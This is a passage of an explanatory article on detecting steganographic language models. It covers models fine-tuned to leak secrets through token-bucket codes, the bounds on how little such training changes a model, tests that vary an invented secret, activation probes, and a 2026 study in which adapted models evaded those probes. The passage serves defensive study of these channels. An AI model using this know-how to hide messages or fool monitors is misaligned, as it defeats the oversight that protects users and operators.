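Benchmark scores have the same problem. The table shows the steganographic models' average loss, in percentage points, across four tests of knowledge and common sense. Each range covers four versions of the code. For the models in the last column, Westphal and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction-following examples into the training.

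| Model | Fine-tuning | Loss, hiding examples only | Loss, ordinary examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | LoRA | 9.1–18.1 | 2.7–7.3 |
| Llama 8B | Full | 14.7–19.5 | 6.6–11.6 |
| Ministral 8B | LoRA | 9.9–19.4 | 3.3–4.9 |
| Ministral 8B | Full | 31.3–33.0 | 20.3–24.9 |

Including the ordinary examples in training reduced the damage, but the models still leaked secrets. With one code, the LoRA version of Llama leaked the complete secret more often than it had without them (38% instead of 30%). The fully fine-tuned Ministral models were the most visibly damaged but also among the most reliable at leaking, with exact matches in 57% to 78% of answers when trained only on hiding examples. An attacker would probably prefer a less reliable model that people are more likely to use. In the June 2026 follow-up by Westphal and colleagues, the damage varied just as much between models. On a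 set of school mathematics problems, the steganographic Ministral lost 11.8 points, while Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, lost none.

Harmless fine-tuning can cause similar losses. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Llama 8B on three tasks lowered its accuracy on other tasks by 27.8% to 38.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets of its old ones, so harmless fine-tuning often produces both a high divergence and a poor benchmark score. A bank therefore shouldn't count the two as separate warning signs.

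### Two lower bounds

The models in these experiments hid one bit per token. Westphal and colleagues wanted to show that a model could hide far more without changing more than a harmless model does. Suppose a code divides the vocabulary into n buckets, so that each token carries log₂ n bits, and the model always writes its most probable token. To send a particular value, it has to make a token from the required bucket the most probable. The easiest choice is the token in that bucket with the highest probability under the base model.

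The first theorem gives the smallest KL divergence D(Q‖P) that achieves this, where P contains the base model's probabilities and Q the fine-tuned model's. The cheapest method is to raise the required token and lower the tokens above it until they are level, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Before rescaling, the common level r is the geometric mean of the original probabilities of these tokens. If m tokens share that level and the remaining tokens have a total probability of u, the minimum divergence is

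log(1/Z), where Z = m · r + u.

In one case out of n, the top token is already in the required bucket, so nothing has to change. The average is therefore at least (n − 1)/n times the average of log(1/Z) over the other cases.

In their example, the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the rest share 0.2, and the required token is the second one. Then

r = √(0.5 · 0.3) ≈ 0.3873,

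Z ≈ 2 · 0.3873 + 0.2 = 0.9746,

log(1/Z) ≈ 0.026 nats.

After rescaling, each of the two tokens has a probability of about 0.397. With 1,024 buckets, each token carries ten bits, and the factor 1023/1024 makes almost no difference. Westphal and colleagues convert the result to 0.038 bits per token, which is tiny compared with the payload and the changes that harmless fine-tuning causes.

The second theorem concerns the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the tokens that the base model would have chosen. If the required token differs from the base model's choice, the fine-tuned model can give each of them a probability of at most one half, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2. If they are the same token, the perplexity can be 1. On average it is therefore at least

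2^((n − 1)/n).

That is about 1.41 for two buckets and just under 2 for 1,024. The minimum never exceeds 2, no matter how many bits each token carries. Westphal and colleagues conclude from the two bounds that defenders need methods that don't compare normal and steganographic distributions.

### Why ten bits per token would be conspicuous

A lower bound gives the least change that a channel requires, but it doesn't show that any channel can work with so little. The example also depends on the required token being the second most probable, which is true for only one of the 1,024 buckets. One other bucket contains the top token, and the remaining 1,022 contain only tokens that share the last 20% of the probability.

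Suppose the best token in the required bucket has a probability of 0.00001, and none of the other tokens outside the top two has more than about 1%. Three tokens now have to be level, so

r = (0.5 · 0.3 · 0.00001)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0114,

Z ≈ 3 · 0.0114 + 0.2 ≈ 0.234,

log(1/Z) ≈ 1.45 nats.

This is 56 times the figure in the example. The attacker's best case would be one token with a probability of about 0.0002 in each of the 1,022 buckets, and even then the minimum would be about 1.23 nats.

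The small figure is more realistic for a code with two buckets, because the second most probable token will often be in the other bucket. The average in the example would then be 0.013 nats per token for one hidden bit. But the figure still depends on the context. If a model gives "Caesar" a probability of 95% after "Gaius Julius" and the best token in the other bucket has 1%, promoting that token also requires a change of about 1.45 nats.

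The perplexity bound has a different weakness. It limits how well the fine-tuned model can predict the base model's choices, but a warden usually measures how surprising the suspect's text is to the base model, as Westphal and colleagues did in their experiments. If every token in a text had a probability of 0.00001 under the base model, the text's perplexity under that model would be 100,000, but the theorem's minimum would still be just under 2.

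A small change in the probabilities can also completely change the text. In the example, the base model always writes the most likely token, which has a probability of 0.5. After fine-tuning, the top two tokens are equally likely, and the slightest advantage makes the model always write the other one. With 1,024 buckets, the model would have to depart from the base model's choice at nearly every position. Random sampling would keep the change in the text as small as the change in the probabilities, but the required token would appear only about 40% of the time, so the attacker would usually read the wrong bucket. No single way of choosing tokens gives the attacker both the ten bits and the small change in the text.

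The models that Westphal and colleagues actually built don't rely on near-ties, because they favour the right bucket as a whole. Suppose a model gets 96% of the bits right, which is typical of their results at a temperature of 0.7, and the base model would hit the required bucket half the time. For a given secret, the divergence is then at least

0.96 · log₂(0.96/0.5) + 0.04 · log₂(0.04/0.5) ≈ 0.76 bits,

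or about 0.53 nats per token. This is 20 times the figure in the example but still far below the 3 to 5 nats that harmless supervised fine-tuning caused in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*. (That paper measured the divergence in the other direction and on different texts, so the comparison is rough.) The argument from fine-tuning therefore holds for codes with one bit per token, but the example doesn't extend it to ten.

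### Evidence over a whole text

Even a tiny divergence adds up over a long text, as with Alice's sign-offs. Cachin's bound has a counterpart for a detector that never misses stego text. If stego text diverges from innocent text by D bits, such a detector must wrongly flag at least a fraction 2^(−D) of innocent texts.

At 0.038 bits per token, a 32-token text has a total divergence of about 1.2 bits. A detector that never misses must then flag at least 43% of innocent texts of that length, which would make it useless. Over 1,000 tokens, the total is 38 bits, and the minimum false-positive rate falls to one in 275 billion. A real detector might do much worse, but the bound no longer gives the attacker meaningful protection. At 1.45 nats (about 2.1 bits) per token, the minimum rate falls below one in a million after ten tokens.

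These calculations assume that the bank knows exactly how an innocent version of the model would write. The bank has the base model, but an innocent version would also have been fine-tuned. If harmless fine-tuning caused a divergence of 3 nats per token, a test against the base model would yield more than 100 times as much evidence per token against the harmless model as against the steganographic one in the example. Longer texts would only make the bank more certain that somebody had fine-tuned the model, which it already knew. The lack of an innocent fine-tuned model for comparison is therefore a more serious problem than the small size of the change.

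A bank could try to build the missing reference. If the publisher released a clean set of training examples, the bank could fine-tune the base model on them several times and check whether the published model differed from these copies more than they differed from each other. But the publisher may have used other examples as well, or trained for longer.

The pattern of the changes might also be informative, even when their size isn't. If a publisher says that a model went through reinforcement learning only, the bank would expect most token positions to stay almost unchanged. A code that dictates a bucket for each of the first 32 tokens would disturb many more positions. This is an inference from the results in *Sparse but Critical*, not a tested method, and a dishonest publisher could say that the model went through supervised fine-tuning. Still, the conclusion of Westphal and colleagues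 is too broad, because their argument rules out using the size of a change as evidence, but not every comparison between two models' outputs.

### Changing only the secret

A bank without a reference can compare the suspect model with itself by changing only an invented secret in the prompt and testing whether the answers depend on it. Fine-tuning affects all the answers, so any general change in style cancels out.

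The reason this works can be written as an equation. Let Q_s be the distribution of the model's answers when the prompt contains the secret s, and Q̄ the average of these distributions over all the secrets. For any fixed reference P,

average of D(Q_s‖P) = I + D(Q̄‖P).

The last term is the general shift away from the reference, which harmless fine-tuning can make very large. I is the mutual information between secret and answer, which is the average number of bits an answer reveals about the secret. The bank can estimate I without knowing P. An attacker can't make I small without also shrinking the payload. If the attacker can always read a random four-letter secret from one answer, I must be about 19 bits.

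Innocent models also have a nonzero I. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, which nobody had trained to hide anything. They told the model not to reveal the PIN and asked it for ten random even numbers. They then inserted different PINs into the prompt and computed how probable the model's list would have been with each. Among five options (four PINs and no PIN), the one that made the list most probable was correct for 77.2% of the lists, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 73% when they excluded lists that contained the PIN or a number very similar to it.

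Warning the model that someone would check for leaks reduced the accuracy to 44% but didn't eliminate the effect. Asking for numbers from 1 to 10 eliminated it, because the model then gave nearly the same list every time. A steganographic model would also need freedom to vary its output to hide its payload, so a bank should test with requests that allow many different answers.

Innocent prose can also depend on a secret. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without mentioning or hinting at it. None of the stories contained the word. But when a model was shown two stories and asked which one had been written with a given secret word, it was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One story written with the secret word "violin" described a stringed instrument with a warm amber glow. Telling the models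 to avoid anything associated with the word often made them write about conspicuously different subjects, which also revealed information about the word.

Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret words, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15. Stories by Llama models with three and eight billion parameters also revealed nothing, although those by a 70-billion-parameter version leaked strongly. Small models can still leak secrets, as Qwen3-8B did with its PIN in number lists. Holtzman and West looked for themes that a reading model could recognise, while Bhardwaj and colleagues used the writing model's probabilities, which can reveal much fainter traces. A reading model would probably also miss a bucket code, because the code changes the words used for a theme but not the theme itself.

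A bank therefore has to measure how strongly the answers depend on the secret, not just whether they do. In a preliminary test with 12 PINs, Bhardwaj and colleagues never identified the exact PIN among the 10,000 possibilities when they used only one list. With about 20 lists per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 new PINs. By contrast, a working steganographic model can reveal its whole secret in a single answer.

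*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) gives measurements of weaker effects. In the experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model played both proposer and verifier. Lorup replaced the proposer's private reasoning with reasoning from another problem, kept the public text and the verifier's response fixed, and measured how much less probable the response became. The average difference was 0.068 nats per token when the verifier could read the private reasoning and 0.022 when it couldn't. The private reasoning still had some influence on the response in the second case because the model's internal representation of the public text contained traces of it.

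The same measurement should produce a much larger effect in a steganographic model. In the standard code, two random four-letter secrets require different bits at about ten of the first 32 positions. If the model puts 96% of its probability in the required bucket, replacing one secret with the other lowers the text's log-probability by an average of at least 2.9 nats at each of these positions. Averaged over the whole text, that is about 0.9 nats per token, or 13 times Lorup's larger figure. The bank wouldn't need the key or the model's activations, only the probabilities that the model computes for its own text. However, this effect has only been calculated, because none of the three trials included a steganographic model.

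Lorup also found that a replacement passage could cause a false alarm if it had a different number of tokens from the original. Every later token then moved to a new position, and this alone could change the probabilities. The bank should therefore use invented secrets with the same number of tokens as the real ones. Searching the answers for the secrets wouldn't be enough. When Lorup planted random strings in the private reasoning, the verifier never repeated them, even when it could read them.

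The hardest part for the bank is guessing what activates the channel. Besides the form and position of the secret, the type of request matters. Westphal and colleagues tested models trained on everyday requests and recovered complete secrets from 11% to 61% of their answers to other general instructions. When the models were asked to summarise encyclopedia passages, the figure was 0% to 5%. One reason may be that the secret came at the end of those prompts instead of the beginning. The answers may still depend somewhat on the secret even when no complete secret can be recovered, but a bank that tests only the wrong kind of request could easily miss the channel. An attacker could also make the channel's activation depend on a particular phrase or date.

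A slow channel would be even harder to detect. If a model hid one bit in each long answer, its output could depend on the secret as weakly as an innocent model's does. The bank would then need to know how much dependence to expect from an innocent model. It could run the same test on the base model, but further training can change that amount too. Across three versions of Lorup's model from the same line of training, the average effect of replacing the proposer's reasoning ranged from 0.034 to 0.048 nats per token. For weak channels, the bank therefore lacks a reference again, though the problem is much smaller. Westphal and colleagues describe detection from outputs alone as an open problem, and looked for the secret in the model's activations instead.

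## January 2026: reading the secret from the model's activations

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can record the model's activations as well as its answers. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal and colleagues use these activations to detect steganography. A steganographic model has to process a secret to hide it, while an ordinary model can mostly ignore it. The secret should therefore be easier to find in the activations of a steganographic model than in those of its base model.

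Finding the secret in a model's activations is not by itself evidence of steganography, because innocent models' activations contain it too. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts give a language model different activations. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and their program can reconstruct the exact prompt from the activations. A powerful enough method could therefore recover a secret in the prompt from any model's activations. Westphal and colleagues instead measure how well the secret can be recovered by linear probes, which can only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add up the results.

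### How the test works

Because the defender invents the secrets, they know the right answers without the attacker's key. Westphal and colleagues generated 1,000 different four-letter secrets and combined each with one of five general instructions, such as "Write a short story about". Each model wrote 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, while the researchers recorded the activations in four evenly spaced layers. A layer of Llama 8B computes 4,096 numbers per token, or about 131,000 for the whole answer. The researchers trained the probes on 800 of the answers and tested how well they predicted the secrets in the other 200. They then repeated the procedure with the base model and compared the scores.

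The instructions differed in style from those used in fine-tuning, which makes the test harder, but the secrets still came after "Key:" or "secret:", as in training. A bank wouldn't know this format, so the results show how well probes work once a defender has found a way to activate the channel.

### Two kinds of probe

A defender who knows the code also knows which 32 bits each secret stands for, and can train a separate probe for each bit. Each of these probes is a logistic regression, which converts the activations a at one token into the probability that the bit is 1:

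p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + c))).

Training sets the weights w and the constant c. Each model has 128 probes, one for each of the 32 bits at each of the four layers. Random guessing would be right half the time.

A defender who doesn't know the code can train a probe to predict the secret itself. Every letter has an embedding, which is its position in the space where the model represents tokens. Westphal and colleagues joined the embeddings of a secret's four letters and compressed the result into a list of 128 numbers, y. They also compressed the activations from all 32 tokens into a list of up to 256 numbers, x. Ridge regression then looks for the matrix B that minimises

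Σ ‖y − Bx‖² + α‖B‖².

The sum measures the prediction errors over the training answers. The last term penalises large weights, so that the probe relies less on chance patterns, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the cosine similarity between the prediction ŷ and the true y,

ŷ·y / (‖ŷ‖ · ‖y‖),

which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. As a rough guide, a probe that identified one of the four letters perfectly and predicted the average for the other three would score about 0.5.

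Westphal and colleagues call the test with the known code white-box and the other one grey-box, although both require the model's activations.

### What the probes found

In the earlier layers, the bit probes generally did about as well on the steganographic models as on the base models. In the final layer, they got 95% to 100% of the bits right for most steganographic models, compared with about 60% for the base models. The final layer determines the next token, so a code made of tokens has to show up there. But because the code is in the tokens, a defender who knows the complete code can usually decode the text without looking inside the model, which limits the practical value of the result.

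The embedding probe is more useful to a bank because it doesn't require the code. Here too the gap was clearest in the final layer, but it was smaller. Westphal and colleagues also tested the 16 models whose training had included ordinary instruction-following examples. These covered four codes, two base models and two kinds of fine-tuning. The embedding probe scored higher on each of them than on the base model. For one version of Llama with LoRA, the similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.51. The paper's abstract says that probes detect secrets with "up to 33% higher accuracy", which appears to refer to this difference of 0.33, although it measures similarity, not accuracy. The bit probes were right at least 96% of the time for 15 of the 16 models, so the ordinary examples didn't hide the secret.

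There were two exceptions among the models trained only on hiding examples. One was a code that used embeddings both to turn letters into bits and to sort tokens into buckets. The bit probes did poorly on it, possibly because Westphal and colleagues scored some of its bits wrongly. On familiar kinds of prompts, the models with this code leaked the complete secret in 26% to 73% of their answers, so their final layers must have carried the bits. When training also included ordinary examples, at least three of the four models with this code reached 96%. Westphal and colleagues also report that one model with this code, a fully fine-tuned Ministral, had 56.7% exact matches but only 53.1% correct bits, which is impossible because every bit in an exact match is correct.

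The other exception, fully fine-tuned Ministral models, is more troubling for a defender because these models were among the most reliable at leaking secrets, yet were generally harder to detect with bit probes. The embedding probe also separated them less clearly from the base model. The channel may have been partly inactive during the test, since the models that had learned to hide secrets in summaries of encyclopedia passages leaked the complete secret in only 2% to 29% of their answers to general instructions. But those trained on everyday requests still did so in 34% to 61%.

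A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using steganography. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model saw test questions during training, explains that the failure shows only that a linear probe can't read the information at the chosen place in the network.

### When the text can't be decoded

A probe might succeed only because the answer spells out the secret in a readable code. Westphal and colleagues tested this with the scrambled payload mentioned earlier. They flipped some of its 32 bits according to a pattern computed from the secret's letters, using 32 random cuts through the embedding space. A reader can't undo the flips without the pattern, and needs the secret to compute it.

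Their conclusion that nobody can decode the payload from the text is slightly too strong, because someone who knew all the cuts could scramble each of the 456,976 possible secrets and look for the one that matched. But a defender doesn't know the cuts, so the control still tests whether the model's activations can expose the steganography when the defender can't decode the output.

The table shows final-layer results for two ways of turning letters into bits before scrambling them. The similarity scores are for the embedding-based code.

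| Model | Fine-tuning | Correct bits, standard letter code | Correct bits, embedding-based code | Similarity, embedding-based code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None (base) | 67% | 61% | 0.34 |
| Llama 8B | LoRA | 99% | 63% | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B | Full | 97% | 64% | 0.49 |
| Ministral 8B | None (base) | 64% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | LoRA | 99% | 66% | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | Full | 72% | 59% | 0.22 |

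Westphal and colleagues counted a model as detected if its score was higher than the base model's and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The bit probes detected only three of the eight steganographic models, all with the standard letter code. Fully fine-tuned Ministral scored 72% but wasn't detected, because its interval started at 68% and the base model's ended at 69%. The embedding probe detected the steganographic models except for fully fine-tuned Ministral, which scored lower than its base model with the embedding-based code.

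So a bank can find signs of a channel without being able to read it, but it can't use a fixed threshold, because the score depends on the prompts as well as the model. The untouched Llama model scored 0.34 here and 0.18 in the earlier example. A threshold of 0.3 would have caught the steganographic model in that example but would have wrongly flagged the untouched model in this one. In their June 2026 paper, Westphal and colleagues found that even base models revealed a lot about the secret when the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The bank therefore has to test the base model with the same prompts and secrets as the suspect model.

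### Would the test flag a harmless model?

All these comparisons use an untouched base model, but the bank wants to know whether its fine-tuned model differs from a harmless fine-tuned one. The measured gap has two parts:

suspect − base = (suspect − harmless) + (harmless − base).

Each term is a probe score, and "harmless" is the score of a similar model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose. Only the difference between the suspect and harmless scores is evidence of a hidden channel. Westphal and colleagues measured the total but didn't test any harmless fine-tuned models, so the size of each part is unknown.

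Harmless fine-tuning could plausibly make a secret easier to read. Suppose a bank trains a model to answer customers' letters and quote their reference numbers. The model has to carry each number through to its final layer, and a probe would probably find it there more easily than in the base model. This false alarm would be easy to recognise because the number appears in the answer. But another model might use a customer code to choose a reply without printing the code. A model that removes account numbers from documents also has to process the digits it leaves out. A defender who saw only the probe scores might mistake either model for a steganographic one.

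*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which trained linear probes on models of EEG recordings (measurements of the brain's electrical activity), gives some support to this concern. Ordinary fine-tuning left information about the task about as easy to read in the early layers as before, but usually made it easier to read in later ones. The steganographic models showed the same pattern. The comparison is loose, since the EEG study did not use language models and probed for information that its models had learned to predict.

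Language models also change more in their deeper layers during ordinary fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after training on four tasks, including school mathematics and the use of software tools. The cosine similarity between the raw activations stayed above 0.96. But when a sparse autoencoder broke the activations down into many separate features, the similarity between the features before and after fine-tuning fell as low as 0.557, with the largest changes in the deeper layers. A change in those layers therefore isn't specific to steganography. The study did not test whether a planted secret became easier to read.

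Researchers have worried about misleading probe scores for years. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives their measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe does nearly as well on random labels, its high score may come from its own capacity to learn patterns rather than from information the model represents clearly. The base model is a similar control in the test by Westphal and colleagues, because it shows how well the same probe does without a hidden channel. But neither control shows how well the probe would do after harmless fine-tuning.

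The June 2026 paper by Westphal and colleagues has the same gap. It sets its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, calculated by repeating the test on base models. The rate for harmless fine-tuned models could be much higher.

### Other traces of fine-tuning

Other researchers have found strong traces of fine-tuning without knowing what to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave a fine-tuned model and its original the same 10,000 unrelated web texts. They averaged the differences between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens and translated the averages into words. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerated the effects of its training. One model had come to prefer cats from training only on number sequences. When the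 researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent based on GPT-5 used these results to work out what 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. It identified the general purpose for 91% of them after at most five exchanges with the models. Without the activation results, the best agent managed 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The traces were still readable when the researchers compared against a version of the model from before its chat training. That would help a bank that isn't sure which version a publisher started from.

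These traces reveal the subject of the training but not whether its purpose was bad. The method identified both a model trained on made-up facts about baking cakes and models that gave risky financial advice. A steganographic model trained on everyday requests may have no single subject to find. Averaging over thousands of unrelated texts would also remove anything that depended on a particular secret, so this method complements the embedding probe but can't replace it.

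The traces also depend heavily on how narrow the training is. Broad chat training left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning examples with an equal amount of ordinary web text, none of their agents averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained research models may be unrealistically easy to study, and the same could be true of the steganographic models. The embedding probe still worked when a quarter of the training examples were ordinary, but an attacker could use a much larger share.

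Fine-tuning also leaves traces in the weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and looks for the main directions in which they changed. It argues that these directions reflect the most important abilities the model gained. But harmless training adds abilities too, so the bank would still need to know which changes are suspicious.

### Studies that included harmless models

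Westphal and colleagues took the idea for their probes from a study that did include harmless fine-tuned models, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025). It looked at companies that let customers fine-tune a model online. A customer can teach such a model to answer dangerous requests written in a secret code. In one code, the message consists of the last word in each line of a poem.

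Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 70B on codes and on harmless tasks, such as answering questions about proteins. They then trained one linear probe on activations from several of these models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe was 99.6% to 100% accurate on the models fine-tuned on harmless tasks, including three that weren't used to train it, and 96.8% to 99.5% accurate on three codes that weren't used to train it. On the poem code, one of these three codes, the probe scored 99.3%, while the fine-tuned model scored 88.5% when prompted to judge the requests itself.

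This is good evidence that a probe can keep working across different fine-tuned models. But the probe classifies individual requests and learns from examples labelled as harmful or harmless, whereas a bank has to classify a whole model without the publisher telling it which answers contain a payload. The harmless models in this study therefore don't show how often the test for planted secrets would raise false alarms.

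More access doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents investigated eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. Giving the agents more ways to investigate raised the risk scores of the malicious models, but also those of some harmless ones.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) shows what a larger control group could look like. The study looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger activates. It used 400 harmless LoRA add-ons to calibrate its detector and another 50 to test it. The calibration set covered eight training datasets, including general instructions, mathematics and programming.

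A bank could apply the same approach to planted secrets. Some of its harmless models should see invented secrets in training but give ordinary answers that don't depend on them. Others should use details from the prompt openly, or use them to make a decision without repeating them. The models should also vary in the amount and type of fine-tuning, since Ministral's results differed so much between LoRA and full fine-tuning. If the test flagged none of 50 such models, that would show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate was below about 6%. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1% would take about 300 models with no false alarms.

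These models would only need to cover the range of scores that honest fine-tuning produces; they wouldn't have to be exact copies of what an honest publisher would have made. A suspect model would stand out if its score lay well above that range. The bank could reuse the control group for every model with the same base, as long as it kept the test prompts the same.

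## June 2026: probes fail against an adaptive attacker, and narrower prompts restore them

A control group would show how often probes flag honest publishers' models, but it wouldn't help against an attacker who expects the probes and prepares a model to evade them. Westphal and colleagues studied such an attacker in *Now You (Still) See Me* (June 2026). They tested probes on five new steganographic models and on versions adapted to evade detection, then looked for prompts on which the probes would work again.

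The new models came from Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 (14B). They used a bucket code that depends on a secret cut through the embedding space. Each secret again had four characters, now drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, including the space. That gives 95⁴, or about 81 million, possible secrets, so each contains about 26.3 bits instead of 19.

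### Scoring a model layer by layer

Westphal and colleagues reused the linear embedding probe from their January test and added a second probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Unlike a linear probe, the network can respond to combinations of activations. This helped in a case described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), where a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

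As in January, the score q for a layer uses the cosine similarity between the probe's guess and the true secret's embedding, but it takes the absolute value and averages it over the test answers. A perfect probe scores 1, but a useless one scores above 0 because absolute values can't cancel out. Two random directions in 128 dimensions, the size used in January, would score about 0.07 on average.

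Westphal and colleagues set each layer's threshold by running the same test on the base model with many batches of prompts and taking the value that only 5% of the scores exceeded. Their rule flags a model only if every tracked layer exceeds its threshold. With four layers whose scores were independent, the rule would flag an untouched model about once in 160,000 tests (0.05⁴). But each layer builds on the one before, so the scores are probably correlated, which would put the true rate somewhere between that figure and 5%. As in January, the rate at which the test flags harmless fine-tuned models is unknown.

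### Each probe missed one model

The table shows how often each model leaked its complete secret and whether the two probes flagged it.

| Model | Exact match | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40.0% | Flagged | Flagged |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | Flagged | Missed |
| Ministral 8B | 61.5% | Flagged | Flagged |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.5% | Missed | Flagged |
| Phi-4 14B | 37.5% | Flagged | Flagged |

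A bank that ran both probes and acted on an alarm from either would have caught all five models. Its false-alarm rate would have been higher, but at most twice that of a single probe. Whether a probe missed a model had little to do with how well the model leaked secrets. Phi-4 leaked complete secrets least often, but both probes caught it.

Overfitting is one possible reason the neural probe missed a model that the simpler linear probe caught. The network has more than 65,000 weights in its first layer alone, and Westphal and colleagues trained it without the penalty on large weights that they used for the linear probe. It may have learned chance patterns in the training answers that didn't recur in the test answers.

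The rule may also have contributed to the failure, because it misses a model if even one layer stays below the threshold. If a steganographic model exceeded the threshold in each of four layers 90% of the time, and the layers were independent, the rule would catch it only 66% of the time. An alternative rule could flag a model if any one of the four layers exceeded a stricter threshold, set so that the base model exceeds it 1.25% of the time in each layer. The total false-alarm rate would still be at most 5%, and a strong signal in the final layer, where the secret stood out most clearly in January, would be enough to flag the model.

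The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested a filter that rewrites a chatbot's answers to destroy messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. When the filter rewrote every answer, it prevented complete recovery of 103 out of 104 messages. When it rewrote only answers flagged by a detector with a low false-alarm target, it prevented complete recovery of just one. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 innocent answers. Such a filter has to make a decision about every answer, whereas a bank that checks a few downloaded models a year can investigate each alarm by hand and so tolerate more false alarms.

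### After the models had adapted

Models adapted against such probes escaped both kinds while still leaking the complete secret in 58% to 79% of their answers.

Each adapted model escaped the neural probe because at least one of its layers scored within the base model's range, which was enough to prevent an alarm. Other layers may still have stood out, so a rule that raised an alarm when any single layer did might have detected some of these models. Enlarging the neural probe helped in only one case, when a probe with a very large hidden layer detected the adapted Phi-4.

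The result makes a clean test much less reassuring for the bank, because a model's publisher may have prepared it to pass. Adding more kinds of probe may not help, because the adapted models also escaped a kind they hadn't been adapted against. Westphal and colleagues therefore kept the same probes and changed the prompts.

### A secret that neither part reveals

To see why the prompts matter, suppose the secret is a single bit, S. A second bit, N, is 0 if the request begins with "Please" and 1 if it doesn't. A third bit, M, appears in the model's activations. It equals S when N is 0 and the opposite of S when N is 1.

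| Wording (N) | Secret (S) | Activations (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four cases are equally common, M is 1 half the time whatever the secret is, so M alone reveals nothing about it. N alone reveals nothing either, because the defender chose the secret without regard to the wording. But anyone who knows both bits can work out the secret. One-time pad encryption works the same way, with N as the key.

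Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, call information that exists only in a combination synergy, and they use this same rule as an example. With I for mutual information, as before, the calculation is

I(S; M, N) − I(S; M) − I(S; N) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

Williams and Beer showed that, in general, this difference is synergy minus redundancy. Redundancy is information that M and N each provide separately, and when it exceeds the synergy, the difference is negative. Here N alone provides no information about the secret, so the redundancy is zero and the difference equals the synergy.

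A linear probe can't learn the rule in the table even if it sees both bits, because a 1 in either column appears with a secret of 1 in one row and 0 in another. A neural network can learn this rule easily, but with a 26-bit secret and thousands of possible wordings, it might need far more examples than a defender can produce.

The defender can avoid this difficulty by controlling the wording, without knowing how the model combines wording and secret. If 90% of the requests begin with "Please", M equals S 90% of the time and reveals about 0.53 bits of the secret. If all of them do, M always equals S, and even a linear probe can recover the secret.

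### The two theorems

Westphal and colleagues turned this idea into two theorems. N now stands for the part of the model's activations that depends only on the prompt's wording, and M for the rest. Y is the answer, and C is its visible content. H(S | C) is the uncertainty about the secret, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the content.

The theorems assume that

- the defender chooses the secret independently of the prompt's content and wording;
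- M and N together determine the answer;
- M alone is enough to determine the content;
- the answer leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about the secret, or H(S | Y) ≤ δ.

Both results follow from a single equation, which accounts for all the uncertainty about the secret:

H(S | C) = I(S; M | C) + I(S; N | M, C) + H(S | M, N, C).

I(S; M | C) is what M reveals about the secret. I(S; N | M, C) is what the wording adds for someone who already knows M. H(S | M, N, C) is what remains unknown to someone who knows all the activations. It can't exceed δ, because the activations determine an answer from which a reader can recover the secret.

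The first theorem describes a model that evades detection perfectly. For every secret s and content c, M must have the same distribution as it has in the base model:

D(P(M | s, c) ‖ P₀(M | c)) = 0,

where P₀ is the base model's distribution. M then can't depend on the secret, so I(S; M | C) is zero. The equation leaves only one place for the secret, the combination of M and N, and the result is

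I(S; M, N) − I(S; M) − I(S; N) ≥ H(S | C) − δ.

A model that leaks reliably and evades perfectly must therefore store nearly the whole secret as synergy.

The second theorem shows what happens when the wording can vary less. The wording can't add more information than it contains, so I(S; N | M, C) is at most H(N | M, C). Suppose that

H(N | M, C) < H(S | C) − δ.

Perfect evasion is then impossible, and the divergence above is greater than zero for at least some secrets and contents. M must reveal at least

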